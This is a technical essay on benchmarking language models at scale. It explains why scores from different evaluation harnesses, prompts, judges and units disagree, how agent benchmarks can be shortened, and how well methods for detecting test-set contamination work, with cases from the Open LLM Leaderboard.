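Sequential halving is a poor basis for a public leaderboard because it drops most models after 30 questions. At that point, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 9 points. Researchers who study shared errors would also have few questions that every model had answered, since only the remaining models take the later rounds. And because each search is for the best model at one task, someone interested in a different task has to run it again. An evaluator who wants usable scores for all models would do better to give every model the same short test, then give the leaders a longer one.

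### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can cut agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 without losing the ranking, compared with 100 to 200 for static tests. One reason is that agent benchmarks are already short. MMLU, a static test, has 14,000 questions, while the eight agent benchmarks that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* examines have between 45 and 307 tasks each, so a 100-fold cut would leave about three tasks at most.

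Agent tasks are also less redundant. In the study, the average correlation between success on one task and success on another ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. With correlations this low, a few anchor tasks cannot represent the rest. Noise may partly explain the low correlations, since most of the benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task.

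The scaffold adds another difficulty, because a shortened benchmark has to work for scaffolds that nobody had tried when choosing its tasks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank them. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task that half the agents solve, 0.21 at either end of the range, and 0.09 for a task that one in ten solves.

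The rule removed 44% to 70% of tasks, shortening the benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, slightly below the range in the survey of evaluation costs. If the remaining tasks cost as much on average as those removed, the $8 million estimate for testing 10,000 models on eight agent benchmarks would fall to between $2.4 million and $4.5 million. The rule does not suit SciCode, which tests scientific programming, because only four of its tasks were in the right range.

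The shorter benchmarks preserve rankings better than scores. In the study, the best methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. But their score predictions explained only 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the methods had data on other agents with the same scaffold.

Most of these results come from strong commercial models, so the choice of tasks would not carry over directly to a hub. A task that half of those models solve may be impossible for nearly every small fine-tune, and would then do little to distinguish them. An evaluator would first have to run the full benchmark on a sample of small models to find the tasks that separate them.

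Some benchmarks can barely be made smaller because the test consists of training a model. Evaluating one new network design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires 80 training runs of 12 hours each, or 960 hours on an H100. Shortening the runs or leaving out some simulations would save money but also change what the benchmark measures.

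## Making scores from different runs comparable

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard gave the model 48.8%, while other software gave it 63.7% on the same questions. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences in how three programs run MMLU: the Berkeley team's original code for the benchmark, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used.

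The three programs' prompts differ only slightly. All of them show the model five solved examples before the question. The Berkeley code and HELM open with a line naming the subject, while the harness omits that line and puts the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differ more in how they determine which option the model has chosen.

### One question, three scoring methods

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, transport by proteins called GLUT4, is correct. Option B is "only in the presence of insulin", and C and D name an enzyme and another kind of transporter. Suppose a model reads the question and gives a 30% probability to "Glucose" as its next token, as if it were starting a sentence. For the four options, it gives these invented values:

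| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the whole answer | Tokens in the answer | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.25 | −7.4 | 12 | −0.62 |
| B | 0.20 | −4.6 | 7 | −0.66 |
| C | 0.05 | −7.0 | 5 | −1.40 |
| D | 0.05 | −9.0 | 10 | −0.90 |

- The Berkeley code compares the probabilities of the four letters and ignores every other token. A has the highest, so the model gets the point.
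- HELM takes the model's most likely next token, whatever it is. Here that is "Glucose", which is not one of the letters, so the model gets nothing.
- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compared whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it. It added up the log-probabilities of the tokens, as Evaluation on the Hub did for language models. B has the highest total, so the model again gets nothing.

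Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Some programs therefore divide the total by the number of tokens. In this example, that puts A ahead again, so the model's answer is marked correct again.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs, with these results in percent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
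| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the Berkeley code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, probably because the five solved examples get most models to answer with a letter. Comparing whole answers lowered the scores of the three larger LLaMA models by 9 to 15 points and raised those of the three weakest models by 7 to 10 points. It also moved Falcon 40B from third place to first.

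When they have to pick a letter, the three weakest models score close to 25%, the same as guessing. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from Hugging Face's evaluation team, suggests that models learn to answer by letter only after a lot of training, so a test that depends on letters can miss knowledge that a less trained model has. The methods therefore partly measure different abilities, and neither 48.8% nor 63.7% is the single correct score.

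The scoring method may not explain the whole gap. A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported that the leaderboard's version of the harness tokenized text incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that a later version raised their scores by about 5 points on average. Volunteers then changed the harness to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

Until then, someone who had retrained LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it with the leaderboard's harness would have got 48.8%, compared it with the published figure and concluded that the training had failed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes model makers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, even after the fix. In response, the HELM team ran models with one simple prompt format and published every prompt and prediction.

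### Correct maths answers marked wrong

Even when every model goes through the same program, a fault in the program can hurt some models more than others. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had such a fault in its mathematics test, the 1,324 hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), it could go wrong at three points:

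- Finding the answer. The model had to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". If it wrote "So it's 1/9" or put the answer in a box, as mathematicians often do, the program found no answer.
- Reading the answer. The program read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0, and could not read "100%" at all.
- Comparing it with the key. The program treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers, and also "k = 1" and "1".

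The user SandInTheDunes pointed out in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that the chat version of a Qwen model did far worse in mathematics than the version it came from. When another user, ChuckMcSneed, raised the same point in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* in October 2024, the leaderboard's staff confirmed that answers in the wrong format did not count even if they were mathematically correct. They said this followed an established way of running the test, in which solved examples show the model the format.

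Their position is defensible, since a model that ignores five examples has made some kind of mistake. But the leaderboard already had a separate test for following instructions, IFEval, and readers assumed the mathematics column measured mathematical ability.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the marking program by changing three lines of code, then re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The new program marked an average of 61 more problems correct per model, which raised scores by 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs because they usually put the answer in a box. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models taking the lead.

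The first four places in the overall ranking, which averages six tests, stayed the same, but some models further down rose by 200 places or more. A model that gained 30 points in mathematics would gain 5 points overall, which is a lot in a list where thousands of models have similar averages.

The leaderboard stopped taking submissions a month later, so the faulty marks had been in place for about eight of its nine months. The cheapest protection for other evaluators is to keep every written answer, because a program can then mark the answers again without rerunning the models.

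### What published scores leave out

Most published scores come from different pipelines, and readers often cannot tell how the evaluator obtained them. *Every Eval Ever*, by Batzner and colleagues, describes a shared database designed to keep this information with each score. Each record covers one evaluation run and lists who ran the test, whether they also made the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used, what the metric means, and whether a higher score is better. A second file can hold the model's answer to every question.

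The database accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing. It also keeps conflicting records. For example, LLaMA 65B has two valid MMLU records, each listing the harness used. This seems better than keeping only one, because readers can see why the scores differ. But it works only if people supply the details, and many do not. About 99% of the evaluation runs are missing the name of the service that ran the model.

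Batzner and colleagues give an example in which even the unit is unclear. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A program adds up the model's losses on the text, $L$, and divides by a count, $N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they take the original model's score from one program and the compressed model's from another, they could mistake a difference in units for damage.

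Per-token perplexity also distorts comparisons between models that split text differently. Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. If both calculations use the same total loss, as Batzner and colleagues state, the reported figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama 2 and 1.05 for OPT. Spreading the loss over more tokens makes Llama 2 look better. Its perplexity is half of OPT's per token, but only 28% lower per word.

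A mismatch of units probably also explains a discrepancy reported on Hugging Face's forum. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61 for Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard had 9.57. Random guessing scores 10% on MMLU-Pro, so the leaderboard's rescaling turns 18.61 into (18.61 − 10) / 90 × 100 = 9.57. The user had reproduced the result exactly but was comparing a raw score with a rescaled one. Their IFEval result, 18.48 against a published 25.19, needs another explanation, because the leaderboard doesn't adjust that test for guessing.

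### Repeating HELM

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce official results. They ran three models, each with about 7 billion weights, on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. Many scores matched, but the reruns of three benchmarks went wrong even with the original instructions.

On Entity Matching, where the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. Both used the same source files and random seed, and their question numbers matched. But a newer version of the data library pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same random draw picked different products. A program that matched questions by number would have compared 1,000 unrelated pairs without warning. Batzner and colleagues caught this because they identify each question by a code computed from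 its text and answer.

On a reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, because each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. In the rerun, the answers were not empty and some were correct. The official run probably used an outside hosting service, while the rerun used a local copy of the model.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on about 92% of marks. Some disagreement is normal because HELM has models pick words partly at random on this test. If a model has a chance $p$ of getting a question right, two independent runs give it the same mark with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is about 92% for a model with a 4% chance on every question. High agreement can therefore occur simply because the model nearly always fails.

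### How often organisations disagree

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used the same database to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of entries, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests they checked for only two settings, the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words) and the maximum length of an answer. For agent benchmarks they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

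This is a minimal requirement, since someone with both settings would still need the prompt and the chat template. But the 96.5% also includes some gaps that do not matter, because temperature has no effect when a program only compares the probabilities of fixed options. A setting missing from the database may also be public elsewhere. For example, the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied about 27,400 results to the shared database, ran every model with one public version of the harness. Batzner and colleagues say the import kept the scores and basic facts about each model, but they do not mention generation settings. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence of what information reaches readers of the combined data than of how carefully evaluators work.

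For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the model's maker and independent evaluators, the makers had supplied none of the required settings and the independent evaluators had supplied 16.6%.

Disagreement between scores is hard to study because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have scores from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

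The same audit also found that only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with results from more than one party have a gap above the threshold. Many of these pairs probably have no two scores on the same metric, so their scores can't be compared. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often matching scores disagree, but it comes from a small group of models that several organisations chose to test. The threshold also does not account for sampling error, so some of the gaps on short tests may be due to chance.

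Some apparent disagreements may also come from treating different models as the same one. The audit lists "Llama 3.2" with scores on MMLU-Pro of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion weights, and the 41-point gap suggests that the two organisations may have tested different models in the family.

### What a single pipeline leaves unsettled

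Most of these problems go away if one evaluator runs every model with the same code, questions, prompt and marking rule. Open Evals warns that the type of GPU, the software that runs the model, the number of questions processed at once and the numerical precision can each change results even with identical code, so the evaluator needs to keep these the same too. But a shared prompt can still favour some models.

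*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) tested 11 models on MMLU with small changes that should not matter, such as replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols. Some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Shuffling the answer options dropped Yi-6b from third to ninth, while the top two models kept their places. This experiment used only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, so sampling error may account for some of the movement among models with nearly equal scores, but it is less likely to explain Yi-6b's loss of 8.3 points. The researchers suspected that Yi-6b had adapted too closely to the benchmark's usual format, but could not check this without its training data.

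*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found even larger effects when it tested 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups that an honest evaluator might use. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup. Four models came first in at least one setup, including Mixtral 8x7B, which was 11th in the standard one. The choice between reading a written answer and comparing the options' probabilities mattered more than the prompt's format or the order of the options.

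Parupudi's detailed results are less dramatic than the conclusion that choosing a harness means choosing a winner. Two models won 24 of the 26 setups, with median leads of about 180 and 100 questions. The other two winners each came first once, by one question and by three. Mixtral never scored above 66.1%, well below the 88% that Gemma got in the standard setup, so it must have won because the setup lowered its rivals' scores. The two setups that compare probabilities do not show the model the options, which is an odd way to test a chat model. An evaluator who avoided those two setups would have found a much more stable leader.

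Shortening a benchmark can make its ranking depend more on the setup. In the study, results on the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones were also more likely to change with the setup. Four models could come first on the full set, compared with an average of 5.1 on 100 random questions and 5.7 on 100 questions chosen for how well they separate models.

Other studies suggest that prompts mostly reorder models of similar quality. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tried three prompts on 15 models. Models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, but the typical change in a model's score was only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, and the top and bottom groups stayed the same. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that, in the worst case, any of six embedding models could reach or come close to first place if it got its best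 prompt and the others got their worst. The larger models moved far less when the others kept their published scores.

An evaluator could test every model with several prompts and publish the range of scores, but this multiplies the cost. Open Evals suggests a cheaper method: spread several prompt formats across questions of similar difficulty, so that each model still answers each question once.

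### Judges, chat models and averages

When a language model marks the answers, the wording of its instructions can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded a judge's instructions in five ways and had it mark four models. On a reading test, the models' ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o came anywhere from first to third. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and the four models may have been close enough for small changes in marking to reorder them. Even so, an evaluator should treat the judge's exact instructions as part of the benchmark.

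A hub-wide evaluation that runs for years also has to plan for losing its judge model. If OpenAI withdrew o3-mini, which grades Humanity's Last Exam, new models would need a different judge, and nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or more lenient grading. The evaluator would have to regrade all the old answers with the new judge, which is possible only if it has saved them. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

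Base models, which are trained only to continue text, are also hard to compare with chat models. A chat model may do badly without its chat template, which a base model has no use for, so giving both the same prompt doesn't test them under equal conditions. Scoring models by the probabilities they assign to fixed options helps base models that would otherwise ramble, but it doesn't test how well a chat model writes an answer. Separate lists would be clearer, but a single list should at least label each model's type and template.

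Averages add another choice, because the mix of tests can decide the order. Suppose a leaderboard compares Heron-Maths and Heron-Med, the two fine-tunes from the earlier example, on three tests and later adds a fourth:

| Test | Heron-Maths | Heron-Med |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 70 | 46 |
| General knowledge | 60 | 59 |
| Medicine | 44 | 72 |
| Average of three | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 68 | 45 |
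| Average of four | 60.5 | 55.5 |

Adding the second mathematics test turns Heron-Med's lead into a five-point deficit, although neither model has changed. If every test has the same weight, two mathematics tests make mathematics count twice. Averaging over questions would give the longest test the most weight. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models unless one scores at least as well as the other on every test and better on at least one. A leaderboard should therefore publish the separate scores and let readers set their own weights.

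### A checklist for comparing two scores

A reader can correct for some differences between runs by converting the scores, as when one is raw and the other rescaled, but most differences require a new run. If details of how the runs were done are missing, a small gap between two scores is weak evidence of which model is better.

1. Do both scores name the exact model, including its size, version and numerical precision? "Llama 3.2" is not enough.
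2. Did both models answer the same questions? Check the version and part of the dataset, and compare the text of the questions as well as their numbers.
3. Were the prompts the same, including the solved examples and their order? For chat models, also check the system prompt and template.
4. Did both tests get the answer in the same way, by comparing letters, comparing whole answers or reading generated text?
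5. For generated text, did both models have the same temperature, length limit and number of attempts, and was any reasoning mode on for both?
6. Did the same version of the same program mark the answers? If a language model did it, check which one and what instructions it had.
7. Are the units the same? A score may be raw or rescaled for guessing, and perplexity may be per token or per word.
8. For agents, were the scaffold, tools and spending limits the same? On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, Batzner and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with one scaffold and 42.2% with another. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% and 51.1%, so the better model depends on the scaffold.
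9. For averages, do both cover the same tests with the same weights?
10. Is the gap larger than the standard error and the usual effect of a prompt? Open Evals saw differences of up to 7 points when the same model answered the same MMLU questions in equivalent formats.

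## Checking whether models were trained on the test questions

Comparing two models on the same test is misleading if one of them has already trained on the questions, even when the test conditions are identical. On a hub this can easily happen by accident. The test sets are public files on the same site where people collect training data, and anyone can copy the questions into a new dataset under another name. Someone who trains on that dataset may never learn where its questions came from. Fine-tunes and merges of a model also inherit what it learned. If Heron-Maths trained on the answers to a mathematics test, Heron-Blend may also score too high on it, even though its maker did no training.

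### Copies, paraphrases and similar questions

Suppose a test includes the question "A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each. How much does she earn?" A model's training data could contain this question word for word, a paraphrase such as "What does a baker make from a dozen $3 loaves?", or a similar question about a florist who sells 15 roses at $4 each. The model can recall the answer, $36, from the copy or the paraphrase. The florist question can only help it learn the method, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

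*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts exposure as contamination if keeping the test secret would have prevented it. Secrecy would have kept the copy and the paraphrase out of the training data, but not the roses. Some problems can occur even with a secret test. A private medical question may come from a published case report in the model's training data. Or a model may have been trained on one pattern of question so often that it skips the reasoning, and fails if someone changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

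Training on close variants of test questions can inflate a score about as much as training on copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that matched a test question in content but not in wording. They then fine-tuned models on such items. Scores rose even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks, so the models had improved at the test without improving much at the subject. Training on questions that only covered similar topics had no such effect.

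### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. A program splits each question into short sequences of words and looks for them in the data. *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public site, does this for several open collections of training text and lets users submit new benchmarks.

For most models on a hub, outsiders cannot search the training data for test questions, because the uploader has neither published nor described it. The search also misses paraphrased questions, which share few runs of words with the originals, and it can flag harmless overlap. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. If a model was trained on Wikipedia, its training data includes the passages but not necessarily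 the questions.

### Unusually high probability

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can examine the model itself. Most training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so a test question that was among them should get an unusually high probability. This check requires the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but many closed services don't reveal them.

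But models also assign high probability to short, ordinary sentences they haven't seen. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a question, unless the evaluator compares it with the probability of similar questions the model can't have seen. Such questions are hard to find. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that these methods work less well on paraphrases.

A negative result may only mean that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leaked share of a benchmark that a check would detect 80% of the time, if it may wrongly accuse 5% of clean models:

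$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the gap between the average detector scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. With 1,000 questions, about 16% of the benchmark must have leaked if the gap is 0.5, and about 39% if it is 0.2. These figures are rough because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. They also added test questions to a small model's training data in different forms. Exact copies left the clearest trace, then paraphrases, then copies with the words shuffled.

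### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues' method doesn't need unseen questions because it uses the order of the test file. A model trained on the whole file has learned which question follows which. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order.

Suppose a file has three questions. The evaluator joins them into one text in each of the six possible orders and asks how probable the model finds each text. These log-probabilities are invented:

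| Order | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (published) | −80.2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −83.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −82.7 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −83.4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −82.9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −83.0 |

The published order of three questions would come first one time in six by luck. If a file has 30 questions in ten groups of three, the chance of the published order coming first in all ten by luck is one in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. Oren and colleagues use a less demanding version. They measure how far the published order scores above the average of the shuffled orders in each group, then test whether the gaps are above zero overall.

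To see how many copies of a test set their method needs to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The method clearly detected every test set that appeared ten times or more, but detected none of the three that appeared once. It became reliable at about four copies. It found little in well-known open models. The one notable result was for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC, with a p-value (the chance of a result this extreme from a model not trained on the test set) of 0.001. They checked roughly 30 combinations of model and test set, so at least one such result would turn up by luck about 3% of the time, and they call this one borderline.

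*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same method and flagged every model it checked except the base version of Google's Gemma 7B. Some of these flags may come from how the benchmark files are ordered. XQuAD, one of the benchmarks, asks several questions about each passage and lists them together, so even a model that wasn't trained on them could assign a higher probability to the published order. Gemma wasn't flagged on the same files, which suggests that the ordering isn't the whole explanation.

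A more basic weakness for a hub is that people who fine-tune models usually shuffle the training examples, which destroys the order that the method detects. The method is better suited to base models trained on a test file as one long document.

### Newly written twins

An evaluator can also write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and check whether the model scores lower on them. GSM1k (2024) is such a set for GSM8K, the school-mathematics test. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models, and it can reveal memorised answers whatever form the leak took.

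A drop in score from the old questions to the new ones suggests that a model was trained on the old ones only if the drop is larger than chance would produce. For a model that gets about 80% on 1,300 old questions and 1,300 new ones, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance. The new questions may also be slightly harder. In that case every model will do worse, and the evaluator should look for those that drop much more than the rest.

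In *[FLAG] contamination MATH bond005/meno-tiny-0.1*, a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard measured how often a small model could continue a question with exactly the right five tokens, using both the original test questions and rewritten versions. On GSM8K, the model did so 26.3% of the time for the original questions and 23.3% to 24.0% for three rewritten sets. On MATH, the benchmark it was accused of training on, the rates were almost the same, at 35.2% for the original and 35.0% for two of the three rewritten sets. The GSM8K gap is more suspicious, but the model could have inherited it from its parent model.

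New questions can also overturn research findings. The Decoder article *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study of training methods that appeared to improve Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. Those methods failed on newly created questions, where only training with correct feedback reliably helped.

Twin questions would miss some of what Spiesberger and colleagues found. If training on close variants improves a model on every question in the style of GSM8K, the model will also do well on the twins. Detecting this effect requires a different test of the same skill.

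### How well the detectors work

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading detectors on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the models had trained on. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures.

One part of the study tested the detector LLM Dataset Inference on three sizes of OLMo 2, which had been trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The detector compares a suspect set of questions with a similar set that the model was not trained on. It correctly identified the GSM8K training questions, but also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP for all three models. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15. The errors probably occurred because a benchmark's training and test parts differ slightly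 in style or difficulty, and the detector treated that difference as evidence of training.

Zarzecki and colleagues still see a use for another of the three, CoDeC, which measures whether showing a model other questions from a dataset makes it less confident. Comparing many models' CoDeC results on one dataset and looking for outliers can roughly indicate which models to investigate, and a hub-wide evaluation would include enough models to do this.

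Reinforcement learning makes detection harder. The model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers, so the training doesn't directly raise the probability of any fixed text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models this way on mathematics and logic problems from known tests. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and three probability-based detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

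The paper's own method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, then to solve it again in a different way, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step. A model that has seen the problem tends to reason the same way both times. The method averaged an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other, which is a real improvement but still weak evidence about any single question. Two of the four tests were AIME competition sets with only 30 problems each, half of them seen, so their AUCs can easily be off by 0.1. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces of reinforcement learning in the model's internal layers, which is possible on a hub because the weights are public.

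Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier leaks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models fine-tuned on test questions. After further reinforcement learning, most detectors did worse, but much of the score inflation remained. When a reasoning model was fine-tuned on test questions as a final step, most detectors did little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning is now a normal stage of training, so a contaminated model can pass these checks even if nobody meant to hide the leak.

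Evaluators can also overestimate how much contamination contributes to high scores. The thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025) found that no technique it tested could reliably identify mathematics questions that had leaked into ordinary training text. But it also found only modest gains from such leaks, and concluded that they are unlikely to be the main reason for models' recent progress in mathematics.

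### False alarms across 10,000 models

A detector that works well on one suspected model can be useless for screening a whole hub. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are contaminated, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. It would flag 90 of the 100 contaminated models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged models would be contaminated, even though both error rates are lower than an evaluator would expect from the studies above.

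The table shows what would change this.

| Case | Contaminated models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% contaminated, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10% contaminated, 5% false alarms | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Requiring two detectors to agree, which looks like the cheapest solution, works this well only if the detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two methods based on probability will often make mistakes on the same easy questions, and the thesis found that combining techniques barely helped. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more contaminated models, so the 90 in the third row is an optimistic estimate.

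Checking each model on several benchmarks makes it more likely that a clean model will be flagged. With six tests per model and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 26% of clean models would get at least one flag if the errors were independent. Zarzecki and colleagues used a looser threshold, which allows 10% false alarms even when its assumptions hold. At that rate, the figure would be 47%.

The last row is a reason to check models where contamination is more likely, such as those at the top of a ranking or those that score far above their parent models. It also helps to know which models derive from which. If a detector wrongly flags Heron, it will probably flag Heron's fine-tunes for the same reason, and a hub could have hundreds of them. Testing the base model once and then looking for changes in its descendants would avoid counting one mistake hundreds of times.

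### Suspected entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard relied mostly on users to report models that might have been trained on test questions. In the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a user pointed out that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained questions from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six tests at the time. One of them, Nectar, listed TruthfulQA as the source of those rows. The discussion produced a list of ten suspected models from the top 20, most of them merges or further fine-tunes of one another. SOLAR and a model descended from it were listed by mistake, because SOLAR's maker had used a cleaned version of the data.

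Staff ran an unfinished detection tool and reported that the models they tested were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. They flagged those models and began hiding flagged models by default. Users asked for the same check on every model. Staff replied that this would take too much computing, because the leaderboard had not saved the token probabilities from its original runs. Saving them would have taken some storage, but later checks would have needed far less computing.

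Some users objected that the flagged models were the best they had tried for conversation and role-play. They may well have been right, since leaked test questions inflate a model's score without making the model bad.

Because of merging, models soon came to be suspected of contamination faster than staff could investigate them. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* describes one suspected model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, which many people had used in merges before its maker deleted it. One user traced a popular model, Beagle14-7B, back to Marcoroni through a chain of other models and called Beagle14-7B "definitely contaminated". But the evidence against Marcoroni itself was its ancestry and an unexplained rise in its TruthfulQA score. The maker of Beagle14-7B agreed that their own models should be flagged. Staff said they had no good way to make uploaders declare parent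 models or training data, and that they had to check every report by hand.

They also refused to automate the flags, explaining in *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data* that people could use an automated system against a competitor's model.

A rival raised what staff believed was the first flag on the second version, in *FLAG*. The accused model, Homer-v0.5, had improved greatly on MATH and got worse at everything else. The rival's evidence was that the model could continue MATH test questions with the right five tokens 38.8% of the time, only slightly more often than Qwen's official model, at 37.5%. Staff waited for the maker, who searched the training data and found near-copies of test questions in Nvidia's OpenMathInstruct-2. For example, the test includes a question about finding $k$ when $-2x^2 + 4x + 5$ is written as $a(x-h)^2 + k$, and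 the training data has the same question about $3x^2 + 4x + 5$. The maker apologised, promised to clean the data and accepted a flag.

It isn't clear that this was a leak. The two questions have different answers (7 and 11/3), so memorising one doesn't give the other. Nvidia had generated many of its questions from MATH's official training part, which resembles the test part. If this one came from there, keeping the test secret would not have prevented the similarity, and under Angulo and colleagues' rule, training on it would count as practice on a familiar pattern. The flag was still useful to readers interpreting the score.

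In the same discussion, staff said they had not found a detection method that was "systematically reliable". They hoped to have something better for a third version of the leaderboard, but it closed before that version came out.

### Hidden tests, fresh questions and other defences

Since detection is so unreliable, it makes sense to keep the test questions out of training data. The common ways to do this differ in how much they reduce openness.

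| Defence | What it prevents | What gets past it | Cost in reproducibility |
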